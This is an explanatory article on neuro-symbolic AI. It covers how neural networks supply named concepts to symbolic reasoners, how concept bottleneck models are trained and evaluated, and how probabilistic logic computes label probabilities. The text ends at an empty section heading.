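# Neuro-symbolic explanation: neural networks that supply concepts and symbolic reasoners that explain conclusions

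## What the neural network does and what the symbolic reasoner does

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named facts. In one common form, a neural network takes a raw input, such as a photograph, and outputs values for a few variables that people have names for. A symbolic program then derives a conclusion from those values. Because the program follows written rules, it can list its steps, and developers offer that list as the explanation of the conclusion. The list leaves out how the network produced those values, so how much of the system's behaviour it explains is an open question.

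### The driving example

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, introduce such systems with a simple driving task. The input is one image from a car's dashboard camera, and the output is a decision whether to stop. In between come three yes-or-no variables: whether the image contains a pedestrian, a red light or a green light. One rule connects them to the decision:

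(pedestrian or red light) ⇔ stop

The car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For a given image, the network might output a probability of 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". When these are rounded to yes or no, only "red light" is a yes. The program applies the rule and concludes "stop", and its explanation is that there is a red light and the car must stop at red lights.

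A concept is a variable with a human-readable name and a small set of values, such as "red light: yes or no". The concept extractor is the neural network that maps an input to concept values, or to probabilities over them. The reasoner, which Marconato and colleagues call the inference layer, is the symbolic component that derives a conclusion from the concept values. Knowledge means the rules and constraints that developers give to the reasoner. The label is the pipeline's final output, here "stop" or "go", and also the training target for that output. Grounding is the link between a concept's name and whatever in the input makes the network output that concept. If "red light" comes out as "yes" when and only when the image contains a red traffic light, the concept has the grounding its name suggests.

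The rule does not use "green light", so a mistake about that concept never changes the decision. Someone who watches only the car's decisions would therefore not notice the mistake.

The task is a cut-down version of a real dataset, BDD-OIA. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Xu, Yang and colleagues selected 22,924 five-second driving clips, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". Later researchers turned the reasons into concepts and wrote rules that derive the actions from them. In the version used in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), a left turn is possible if at least one concept permits it and none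 forbids it. The concepts that forbid it are a missing left lane, an obstacle and a solid line.

### Three questions about one decision

A passenger who asks why the car stopped may want to know any of three things:

1. Why does "stop" follow from the concept values?
2. Are those values true of this image?
3. How did the network compute them from the pixels?

The derivation shows why "stop" follows from the concept values and the rule, and anyone can repeat the inference on paper. It doesn't show whether the values are true. If the network has mistaken a van's brake lights for a traffic light, the inference is still valid but its premise is false. The derivation also doesn't show how the network got the values from the pixels. Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever the cars ahead are standing still. It will often be right, because cars do stand still at red lights, but a reader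 of the explanation would have the wrong idea of how the network reached its output.

Answering one of these questions therefore does not answer the others. Marconato and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of neuro-symbolic systems, but only if the concepts are grounded correctly.

### Why the work is divided

Rules alone fail on raw pixels because nobody can state in terms of brightness values what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. A neural network can learn to recognise one from examples. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, describes the customary split as networks handling perception and logic handling high-level reasoning.

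A single network could also learn when to stop, but the rule would then exist only in its weights, where nobody can read or amend it. Someone who knows traffic law but nothing about machine learning can inspect a written rule. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, so a person can check the decision for each. Developers can also change the rule without retraining the network. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an emergency exception that allows the car to proceed if no pedestrian is on the street.

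Concepts connect the neural network and the symbolic reasoner. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes them as a natural link between learning and reasoning, because they can serve as the primitives from which people build more complex rules.

Xu and colleagues point out two disadvantages of this division. A system with intermediate decisions can lose information along the way but not gain any, and the failure of one module can compromise the whole. In the driving example, the reasoner receives only three values. A fallen branch across the road is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so the car drives on, even though the reasoner made no logical error.

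### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

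An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases, a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights don't show how the system reached its answer. They therefore want to keep human opinion of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness.

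The driving network that Xu and colleagues built for BDD-OIA outputs an action and a set of reasons side by side, both computed from the same internal features. Training minimises the error on the actions plus a weighted error on the reasons. No step computes the action from the reasons, so nothing in the design prevents the network from outputting "stop" alongside "traffic light is green". The reasons are likely to be plausible because the network is trained to reproduce what human annotators wrote. Xu and colleagues found that training on reasons also improved the predicted actions. This is evidence that the two tasks use common features, but it does not show that a given reason produced a given action.

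In the pipeline, the reasoner derives the action from the concept values. The derivation records what the reasoner did, so it is fully faithful for that step. This holds only when the rules run at prediction time. Marconato and colleagues describe one family of systems that use the knowledge only during training, to penalize inconsistent outputs. The network alone then predicts the label. A derivation attached to such a prediction would be a reconstruction that might well match the label but would not show how the system produced it.

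Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that a model's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They doubt that any explanation of a neural network will be strictly faithful and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it. In a neuro-symbolic pipeline, each part has to be graded separately, because a perfect record of the reasoner's steps is no evidence about the concept extractor.

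### From symbol grounding to neuro-symbolic systems

The word "grounding" comes from a debate about the mind. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. A symbolic program manipulates symbols by their shape alone. People can interpret the symbols, but then the meaning is in the people's heads. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

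He proposed a hybrid solution. Feature detectors connect some elementary names, such as "horse" and "stripes", to the world by picking out horses and stripes in sensory input. He suggested neural networks for learning these detectors. Other names can then be connected to the world through definitions that use the elementary names. For example, if "zebra" means "horse" and "stripes", someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one. This resembles the modern pipeline, with learned concepts at the bottom and symbolic combinations above them.

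Harnad's proposal differs from modern pipelines in three ways. First, he was concerned with intrinsic meaning, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains as meaning that does not depend on interpretation by outside agents such as humans. He noted that, strictly speaking, this is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. A car only needs its "red light" variable to be on when there is a red light. Second, Harnad rejected a free-standing symbolic module, and modern pipelines usually have one. The reasoner in the driving example would work the same if someone renamed "red light" to "x2". Third, his networks learned from feedback that told them the right name for each input. Marconato and colleagues report that most current systems train on labels alone, because annotating concepts is expensive. A network trained only on "stop" and "go" gets no feedback about the word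 "pedestrian", so it can learn reasoning shortcuts, which assign the wrong meanings to concepts but still yield the right labels.

Systems close to the present form appeared in 2018 and 2019. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids with questions such as how many red objects there are. One set of networks turned the image into a table of each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network turned the question into a small program, which ordinary Python code ran on the table. The system answered 99.8% of questions correctly after training on 4,000 images, 270 annotated programs and a larger set of question-answer pairs.

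Yi and colleagues claimed "full transparency" for the reasoning process. This is true of the program's execution, except when the program's steps do not fit together and the system picks an answer at random. But neural networks produce the table of objects and the program itself, and whether those networks are transparent is a separate question. By comparison, an earlier program-writing system tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the correct answer. Even with 9,000 annotated programs to learn from, it recovered only about half of the true programs.

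Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed the annotations of object properties and programs. Their system learned colours, shapes and materials from images paired with questions and answers, starting with simple scenes and short questions. It classified the properties of objects in new images with about 99% accuracy. It did less well on spatial relations, which they attributed to a lack of CLEVR questions that ask about such relations directly. The result is encouraging for learning concepts without concept annotations, but a question about the colour of a cylinder, paired with the answer "red", is very nearly an annotation. The label "stop" provides much less information about which concept was responsible.

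*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) then gave a general name to networks whose prediction depends on the input entirely through named concepts.

### How readable existing systems are

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies from 2013 onwards by explainability. Their two criteria were whether people can read the intermediate representation that the network passes to the symbolic part and whether they can follow how the system reaches its decision.

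| Explainability | Intermediate representation | Decision | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Implicit | Implicit | 74 |
| Medium-low | Partly explicit | Partly explicit | 110 |
| Medium | Explicit, or else the decision is | Explicit, or else the representation is | 3 |
| Medium-high | Explicit | Explicit | 1 |
| High | None needed, as network and logic share one representation | Explicit | 3 |

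The two lowest classes contain 184 of the 191 studies (96%). The top class consists of work on logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula. Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gain in explainability from adding symbolic methods is less evident than many had imagined.

The counts depend a good deal on judgement. Zhang and Sheng place an earlier system by Marconato and others in the lowest class. Like the driving example, that system uses a network to predict concepts such as colours or digits and explicit rules to derive the answer. They acknowledge that the rules are explicit, but object that nobody can directly inspect the weights and activations that produce the concepts. Yet they rate a question-answering system as medium, partly because people can verify its neural networks' outputs on specific inputs. People can also verify "red light: yes"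 by looking at the image. Zhang and Sheng rate a driving system that searches automatically for a readable control program as medium-low.

Zhang and Sheng also give each system one grade, but the pipeline would need several. Its rules are as readable as those of any system in the top class, while the computation inside its concept extractor is as opaque as that of any system in the bottom class. Neither criterion covers whether the image contained a red light.

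## How a network learns to output human-level variables

A network's "red light" output tracks red lights only if something in training links the two. Usually, someone annotates each training image to show whether it contains a red light, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the annotations. Some pipelines skip this step and train only on labels for the final conclusion. Marconato and colleagues warn that the "red light" output may then represent something else. Other systems take their annotations, or the list of concepts itself, from another AI model.

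### Training on annotated concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts the values of a fixed list of concepts, then computes the label from those predictions alone. Developers can convert an ordinary image classifier into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values to the training loss. Only the training images need concept annotations.

Let g be the concept extractor and f the part that computes the label. Each training example has an input x, true concept values c and a label y. L_C measures the error on the concept values and L_Y the error on the label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three training schemes:

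- **Independent:** g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). During training f receives the true concept values, but in use it receives predicted ones.
- **Sequential:** g trains in the same way, and then f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to the typical mistakes of g.
- **Joint:** g and f train together and minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

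The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept value. With λ near zero, the model is in effect an ordinary classifier whose middle-layer units have concept names but are barely trained to match them. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training.

In all three schemes, f is learned. A neuro-symbolic pipeline replaces f with written rules, which need no training. Its developers can still choose whether to train g only on annotations, as in the independent scheme, or to also update it using errors on the label, as in the joint scheme.

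The original 2020 experiments used two datasets. One contained 36,369 knee X-rays. Its ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The other contained 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Knees: error in severity grade (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concept values |
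|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Label only | 0.441 | 17.5% | not applicable |

The bottleneck reduced performance on the birds but not on the X-rays, and joint training recovered most of the loss. An error rate of 3.4% over 112 concepts means almost four wrong values per photograph. The concepts are absent about 90% of the time, so a network that always answered "no" would have an error rate of about 10%.

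The X-ray model also needed less data: with a quarter of the training set, sequential training matched the ordinary classifier. The researchers give a partial explanation for a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the inputs are normally distributed. Let d be the number of input dimensions, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a model trained on labels only, is at most

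((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 input dimensions, ten concepts and concept noise one tenth of the label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are much noisier than the label, the ratio approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. Concept supervision therefore helps most where people agree more about the concepts than about the label.

Concept training can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. In one test, researchers pasted birds of each species onto a particular type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary classifier got 63% of species wrong, while the bottleneck models still got 48–50% wrong. Many species share a wing colour, so the bottleneck models had learned each colour from images with many different backgrounds.

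### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another value and recomputes the label. In a simulation on the X-rays, replacing the predicted values of two of the ten concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were replaced, the independently trained model did best, because its f was trained on true concept values.

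In a jointly trained X-ray model with λ = 0.01, however, error rose slightly when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. The penalty on concept errors was so small that g and f had settled on values that helped predict the label but no longer matched the concepts' names. A doctor who corrected those values would make the model's predictions worse. Checking only whether the model predicted labels correctly would not have revealed this problem.

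### The cost and quality of human annotation

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, call the need for annotated data the biggest barrier to using these models. A task with m concepts needs m annotations per example. Few suitable datasets exist, so researchers reuse the same ones. Of 123 papers published since 2020, 72 used the bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues found noisy concept annotations in six of the ten most popular datasets.

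In the bird data, crowd workers who were not bird experts annotated 312 attributes, with one worker per annotation. One worker might call a belly "red" and another "reddish-brown". To reduce this noise, *Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. The paper then keeps only the 112 attributes that apply to at least ten species.

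This removes random mistakes, but it also gives some photographs labels that don't match what they show. A photograph in which a branch hides the wings is still labelled "black wings", and so is one of a young bird with different plumage. Because the species now determines all 112 values, a network can score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. High concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network detects wing colour.

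The X-ray annotations came from radiologists and could differ between two knees with the same grade, but they had gaps too. For participants who never showed clear arthritis, radiologists had assessed only the joint space, and the researchers entered zero for everything else. They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images, which left the network too few examples to learn from. The model's explanations therefore cannot include a cyst, even when a radiologist would point to one.

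Small concept errors can add up when a strict rule depends on many concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a network checks images of completed Sudoku boards. Each of 27 concepts records whether one row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 hold. If each concept is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a valid board is 1 − (1 − ε)^27. At 99% concept accuracy, this is about 24%.

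### Turning an image into a table of objects

A flat list of concepts is not enough when an image contains several objects. "Red" and "cube" are both true of a scene with a red ball and a blue cube, yet the scene has no red cube. The table in Yi and colleagues' question-answering system avoids this ambiguity because it has one row per object.

This takes more annotation than a bottleneck model, because someone has to label each object's position as well as its attributes. CLEVR needed no manual labelling, since the program that generated the images also recorded this information. CLEVR also has only three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, or 96 kinds of object. The system's near-perfect score in 2018 showed that a table of objects is a workable interface between a network and a program, but it did not measure how well networks could parse photographs of streets.

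The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner of Mao and colleagues learned from questions and answers instead. It learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each concept word. A network turned each object into vectors for its colour, shape and material, and the probability that an object was red depended on how similar its colour vector was to the vector for "red". The program for a question ran on these probabilities instead of definite values, so the answer changed smoothly with the vectors. Training could therefore trace an error in the answer back to the vectors that caused it and adjust them.

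Annotation had not become free, however. Somebody had to supply questions that isolate one property at a time, and CLEVR generates such questions automatically.

### Annotation by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are trained on large numbers of images paired with text, can label concepts in place of human annotators. A model such as CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "a red traffic light" into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors measures how well the phrase fits the image. Developers can instead give the image to a conversational model and ask, "Is there a red traffic light?" They then use the scores or answers directly as the concept values, or train a smaller concept extractor on them.

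Skirzyński and colleagues describe the typed decision model, a version for software pipelines. A language model answers a fixed set of questions by assigning a probability to each of the given options and choosing one, and a developer's rule maps the answers to an action, such as allowing an AI agent to take its next step. The questions serve as the concepts and the rule as the reasoner, so this is a concept bottleneck model that needs no concept training for the task. It replaces the work of annotation with the computation needed to run a large model on every input.

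Skirzyński and colleagues caution that concepts and annotations from language models can introduce noise that is difficult to quantify. The kind of noise matters as much as the amount. If an annotator mislabels 5% of images at random, a network with enough data can still learn the right concept, because the mistakes follow no pattern. A vision-language model's mistakes are more likely to be systematic. For example, it may report a pedestrian at every zebra crossing because captions of crossings often mention pedestrians. A network trained on its answers will then learn "pedestrian or zebra crossing" instead of "pedestrian".

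Checking the network against more answers from the same model would not expose this, because the network and the model would agree. Only a sample annotated by people can show how often the concept values are true. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, does not report concept accuracy for models without annotated concepts. It measures other properties, such as whether a concept responds to similar-looking image regions.

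### Language models that propose concepts

In the methods described so far, people choose the concepts. That works for knee arthritis, where doctors have standard criteria, but many tasks have no agreed list. A language model can propose one and revise it over several rounds.

Here is one round in an invented version of the driving task. The current concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", and the car stops if either is present. The developers collect images on which this rule gives the wrong label and pass descriptions of them to a language model. The language model proposes two additional concepts, "obstacle in the lane" and "cyclist". A vision-language model then annotates both for 100 new images, and the developers count the errors:

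| Concepts | "Stop" images missed | Unnecessary stops | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, red light | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The same plus cyclist | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| The same plus obstacle in the lane | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They keep "obstacle in the lane" and start the next round with the remaining errors. The new images matter because the language model generated its proposals to fit the old ones.

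Bayesian concept bottleneck models treat this search as statistical inference. The language model supplies the prior, which is how plausible a concept is before it is compared with the labels, and the likelihood comes from the labels themselves. If we assume that each list's rule gives a wrong label with probability 0.1, independently for each image, then going from 12 errors to 4 makes the observed labels (0.9/0.1)^8, or about 43 million, times more probable. Only an extremely unfavourable prior could outweigh that. With fewer images or a smaller improvement, several lists would remain plausible, and the method would keep all of them with different weights.

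A good score shows that the answers to "Is there an obstacle in the lane?" help predict the label, but not that those answers are true. If the vision-language model answers "yes" whenever an image contains hazard lights, and cars usually stop near hazard lights, the concept will score well even though its name is misleading.

### When the concept list is incomplete

If two inputs have the same concept values but different labels, no rule that uses only those values can get both right. The best possible rule picks the most common label for each combination of values, so its accuracy is

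Σ_c max_y P(c, y)

where P(c, y) is the share of inputs with concept values c and label y. Better training of the concept extractor cannot raise this limit.

Alshami and colleagues tested six types of concept bottleneck model on three datasets with human annotations. Three are "hard", meaning they pass yes-or-no values to the final predictor. The other three are "soft" and pass probabilities or other numbers. The last column shows an ordinary classifier with no concepts.

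| Dataset | Hard: concept accuracy | Hard: label accuracy | Soft: concept accuracy | Soft: label accuracy | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 96% | 72–73% | 72–96% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 98% | 9–10% | 98–99% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% | 52–70% | 77–96% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 object-part concepts for 158 classes. Many classes share the same parts, so a list of heads, feet and tails will not distinguish two breeds of dog. Even a predictor trained on the true concept values reached only about 12%, so the hard models, at 9–10%, came close to the best accuracy these concepts allow.

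The soft models' 71–75% is therefore suspicious. Their yes-or-no predictions are as accurate as the hard models', so the extra information about the class must be in the exact numbers, a problem known as leakage. An explanation that lists "head: yes, tail: yes" would omit whatever the model used to distinguish the breeds.

Pascal-Part has four times as many concepts as classes, yet the hard models had much lower label accuracy than the ordinary classifier. Alshami and colleagues report that hard models are also difficult to optimise, so an incomplete concept list is not the only possible reason for their low label accuracy. High label accuracy also doesn't require accurate concepts. The soft model with the highest label accuracy on both CUB and Pascal-Part had the lowest concept accuracy, at 72% and 77% respectively.

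Developers can compensate for missing concepts with a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the final predictor. But according to *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the side channel may carry its own version of a concept, so someone who changes "red light" to "no" can't be sure that this removes the red light's influence on the decision. Developers can instead add the missing concepts to the list and pay for their annotation.

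### Named concepts in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have put named concepts into the planner of a real car, using a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*). The original planner receives a list of objects from the car's perception system and scores each of 146 candidate paths for how human-like it is. The car follows the path with the highest score.

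CW-Net replaces the layer that computes this score. A concept classifier first assigns values to eight or ten concepts for each path, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new scoring layer uses only those values. Training changes only these two parts and minimises the average of two losses, one for wrong concept values and one for departing from the original planner's choice. It used 500,000 annotated driving scenarios for eight concepts and three million for ten. In simulation, driving performance stayed within 1% of the original planner's.

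The scoring layer is a small neural network, not a set of rules, so CW-Net is closer to a concept bottleneck model than to a full neuro-symbolic pipeline. The driver sees a percentage for each concept but no derivation of the decision. Some concepts, such as "stop" and "slow", describe the car's own motion and give the driver little information about why it is stopping.

Concept accuracy averaged 54%. The classifier found 77% of the cases where a concept was present (recall), but only 23% of its positive predictions were correct (precision). Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can reveal what the planner has failed to learn.

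On a private track, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone while the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although there was no stopped vehicle. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car braked at the same spot after the team removed it. The concept value was false, but the scoring layer had used it, so it was still a faithful account of that step.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, although "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. A later analysis found that the planner received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car had stopped because a separate safety system applied the brakes. The driver had seen the low reading and become more cautious even before the analysis.

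In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the work, Tomov (2026) writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample. So is a third test, in which the car stopped near parked vehicles and the display showed "close to another vehicle", because the team used a variant for that concept whose classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer without influencing it. When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the reading fell and the car set off again, which fits the explanation but does not establish it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variant may be less faithful.

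In an online study with recordings from the track, 27 of 30 members of the public and eight of nine Motional staff better understood why the car had acted as it did after seeing the concept values. Another study, with 100 participants, used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, made while a human drove and CW-Net ran in the background. In surprising situations, participants who saw the concept values understood and predicted the planner's behaviour better than those who saw only data about the car's motion. In ordinary situations, seeing the concept values made no significant difference.

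## How the reasoner reaches a conclusion from uncertain concept values

A concept extractor usually outputs probabilities, whereas a logical rule applies to concepts that are either true or false. Developers can round each probability to yes or no before they apply the rule, as in the driving example. But rounding treats a red light with probability 0.51 like one with probability 0.99. It also hinders training, because a slight change to the network's weights usually leaves the rounded values unchanged. Many systems therefore keep the probabilities and use them to calculate how probable each label is.

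### The probability of a label

The calculation goes through every possible assignment of values to the concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that entail the label:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · 1[(c, y) satisfies K]

Here x is the input, y a label, c an assignment and K the knowledge. The last factor is 1 if c and y together satisfy K, and 0 otherwise.

In the driving example, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the four assignments have these probabilities:

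| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

"Stop" has a probability of 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92, which equals 1 − 0.1 × 0.8. "Green light" does not affect this probability because the rule does not use it.

The most likely assignment, a red light and no pedestrian, has a probability of only 0.72, so an explanation that lists just this assignment omits the other two that contribute to the 0.92. The omission is harmless here, but suppose both concepts have a probability of 0.4. The most likely assignment is then no red light and no pedestrian, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the rule derives "go" from it. The sum, however, gives "stop" a probability of 0.64. A car that rounds the concept values before applying the rule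 therefore drives on, even though "stop" is more probable. No single assignment accounts for the 0.64, which complicates the search for minimal reasons described in the next section.

Knowledge can also rule out combinations of concepts. For a road with a single traffic light, developers might add that red and green cannot both be lit. If red has a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1, the impossible combination has a probability of 0.09. The reasoner removes it, which leaves 0.83 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go". It then divides both by their total so that they add up to 1 again, and "stop" becomes about 0.91.

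Multiplying the concept probabilities assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. Without that assumption, two concepts at 0.4 each are compatible with any probability of "stop" from 0.4 to 0.8. It would be 0.8 if the network were unsure about one red shape that could be a traffic light or a pedestrian in a red coat, but not both. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of the field. For instance, rules in DeepProbLog can make several concepts depend on a common cause.

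### Learning digits from sums

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply those probabilities. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it on the addition of two handwritten digits. The program has two lines. One declares that a network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other states that two images add up to Z if the first shows N1, the second shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2. Each training example is a pair of images labeled only with the sum of their digits.

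Suppose a pair shows a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. For the first image, the network outputs 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1". For the second, it outputs 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Only two combinations add up to 1:

- 0 + 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- 1 + 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The correct sum therefore has a probability of 0.50. Training minimises the loss L = −log P, where P is this probability. For a weight θ in the network, the chain rule of calculus gives

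dL/dθ = (∂L/∂P) · Σ_i (∂P/∂p_i) · (∂p_i/∂θ)

where the p_i are the network's outputs. The logic program supplies the middle factor, which measures how much each output affects the probability of the sum. Ordinary neural network training supplies the last one.

Given that the sum is 1, the probability that the first image shows a 0 is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. This is higher than the network's 0.8, so the training step raises the score for "0". The same calculation gives 0.04 for "1", which is lower than the network's 0.1, so that score falls. The scores for 2 to 9 also fall, because those digits cannot be part of a sum of 1. The rules thus turn the label for the sum into a target probability for each possible digit. Marra and colleagues describe a method that uses these targets explicitly and gives the same gradient if it computes them exactly.

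Many sums are ambiguous on their own. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, for example, but only one adds up to 0 and only one to 18. Because the same network reads every image, what it learns from the clear cases helps it with the others. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that they trained to predict the sum directly from both images:

| Training pairs | Direct network: correct sums | DeepProbLog: correct sums |
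|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The direct network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to learn ten digits. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run. When the learned digit recogniser was reused in a new program without further training, it got 93.4% of sums of two-digit numbers right, compared with 60.9% for a direct network trained on 15,000 such sums.

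Labels alone are not always enough. In another experiment, each example had three images of digits, and the only information given was that the third digit was the sum of the first two. Without an extra term in the loss, the network soon output 0 for every image, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. A later section covers this kind of failure, called a reasoning shortcut.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

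With k yes-or-no concepts, the sum runs over 2^k assignments. Three concepts have eight assignments, but the 21 reasons in BDD-OIA would have about two million. A 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 9^81 possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10^21 obey the rules. The general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, so a fast method for it could also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula.

Knowledge compilation moves most of the computation into a step that runs once per formula. A direct translation of "red light or pedestrian" into addition would give 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, because it double-counts images that contain both. A compiler rewrites the formula as "red light, or else no red light and a pedestrian". These alternatives exclude each other, so the system can add their probabilities. Each "and" joins different concepts, so the system can multiply the probabilities of the parts it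 joins. The result is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

The compiled formula is an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. For each new image, the system inserts new probabilities and evaluates the circuit, in time proportional to the circuit's size. A backward pass through the same circuit computes the derivatives for training. Single-digit addition needs 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. Manhaeve and colleagues report that preparing a circuit took about 0.01 seconds and that evaluating it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, these times rose to 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

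A compiled circuit can still grow exponentially with the formula. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can handle the rules of 9 × 9 Sudoku. The paper's method compresses circuits as it builds them, which introduces small errors. The resulting probabilities were far more accurate than those from earlier approximations, but heavy compression sometimes produced a circuit that could not reliably tell a valid board from an invalid one, even though it estimated the number of valid boards well. A derivation from the exact Sudoku rules would be a misleading explanation of that circuit's output.

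### Rules as a penalty during training

Some developers use the rules only to train the network. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a constraint. For a training image labeled "stop", the concept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the label were "go", the penalty would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.5.

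This is the same sum as before and needs the same compilation. After training, the developers discard the circuit, so the network predicts as fast as any other, but nothing checks the predictions against the rules.

In one experiment that shows what a penalty can achieve, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. The constraint was that the marked connections form a path between those two points.

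| Training | Output is a valid path | Output is entirely correct | Individual connections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| With semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |

Valid outputs became ten times as common, but three in ten outputs were still not paths. The researchers deliberately chose a hard constraint and a simple network, so the remaining failures may not be typical, but they show that a network can still break a rule it has learned from.

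### Degrees of truth

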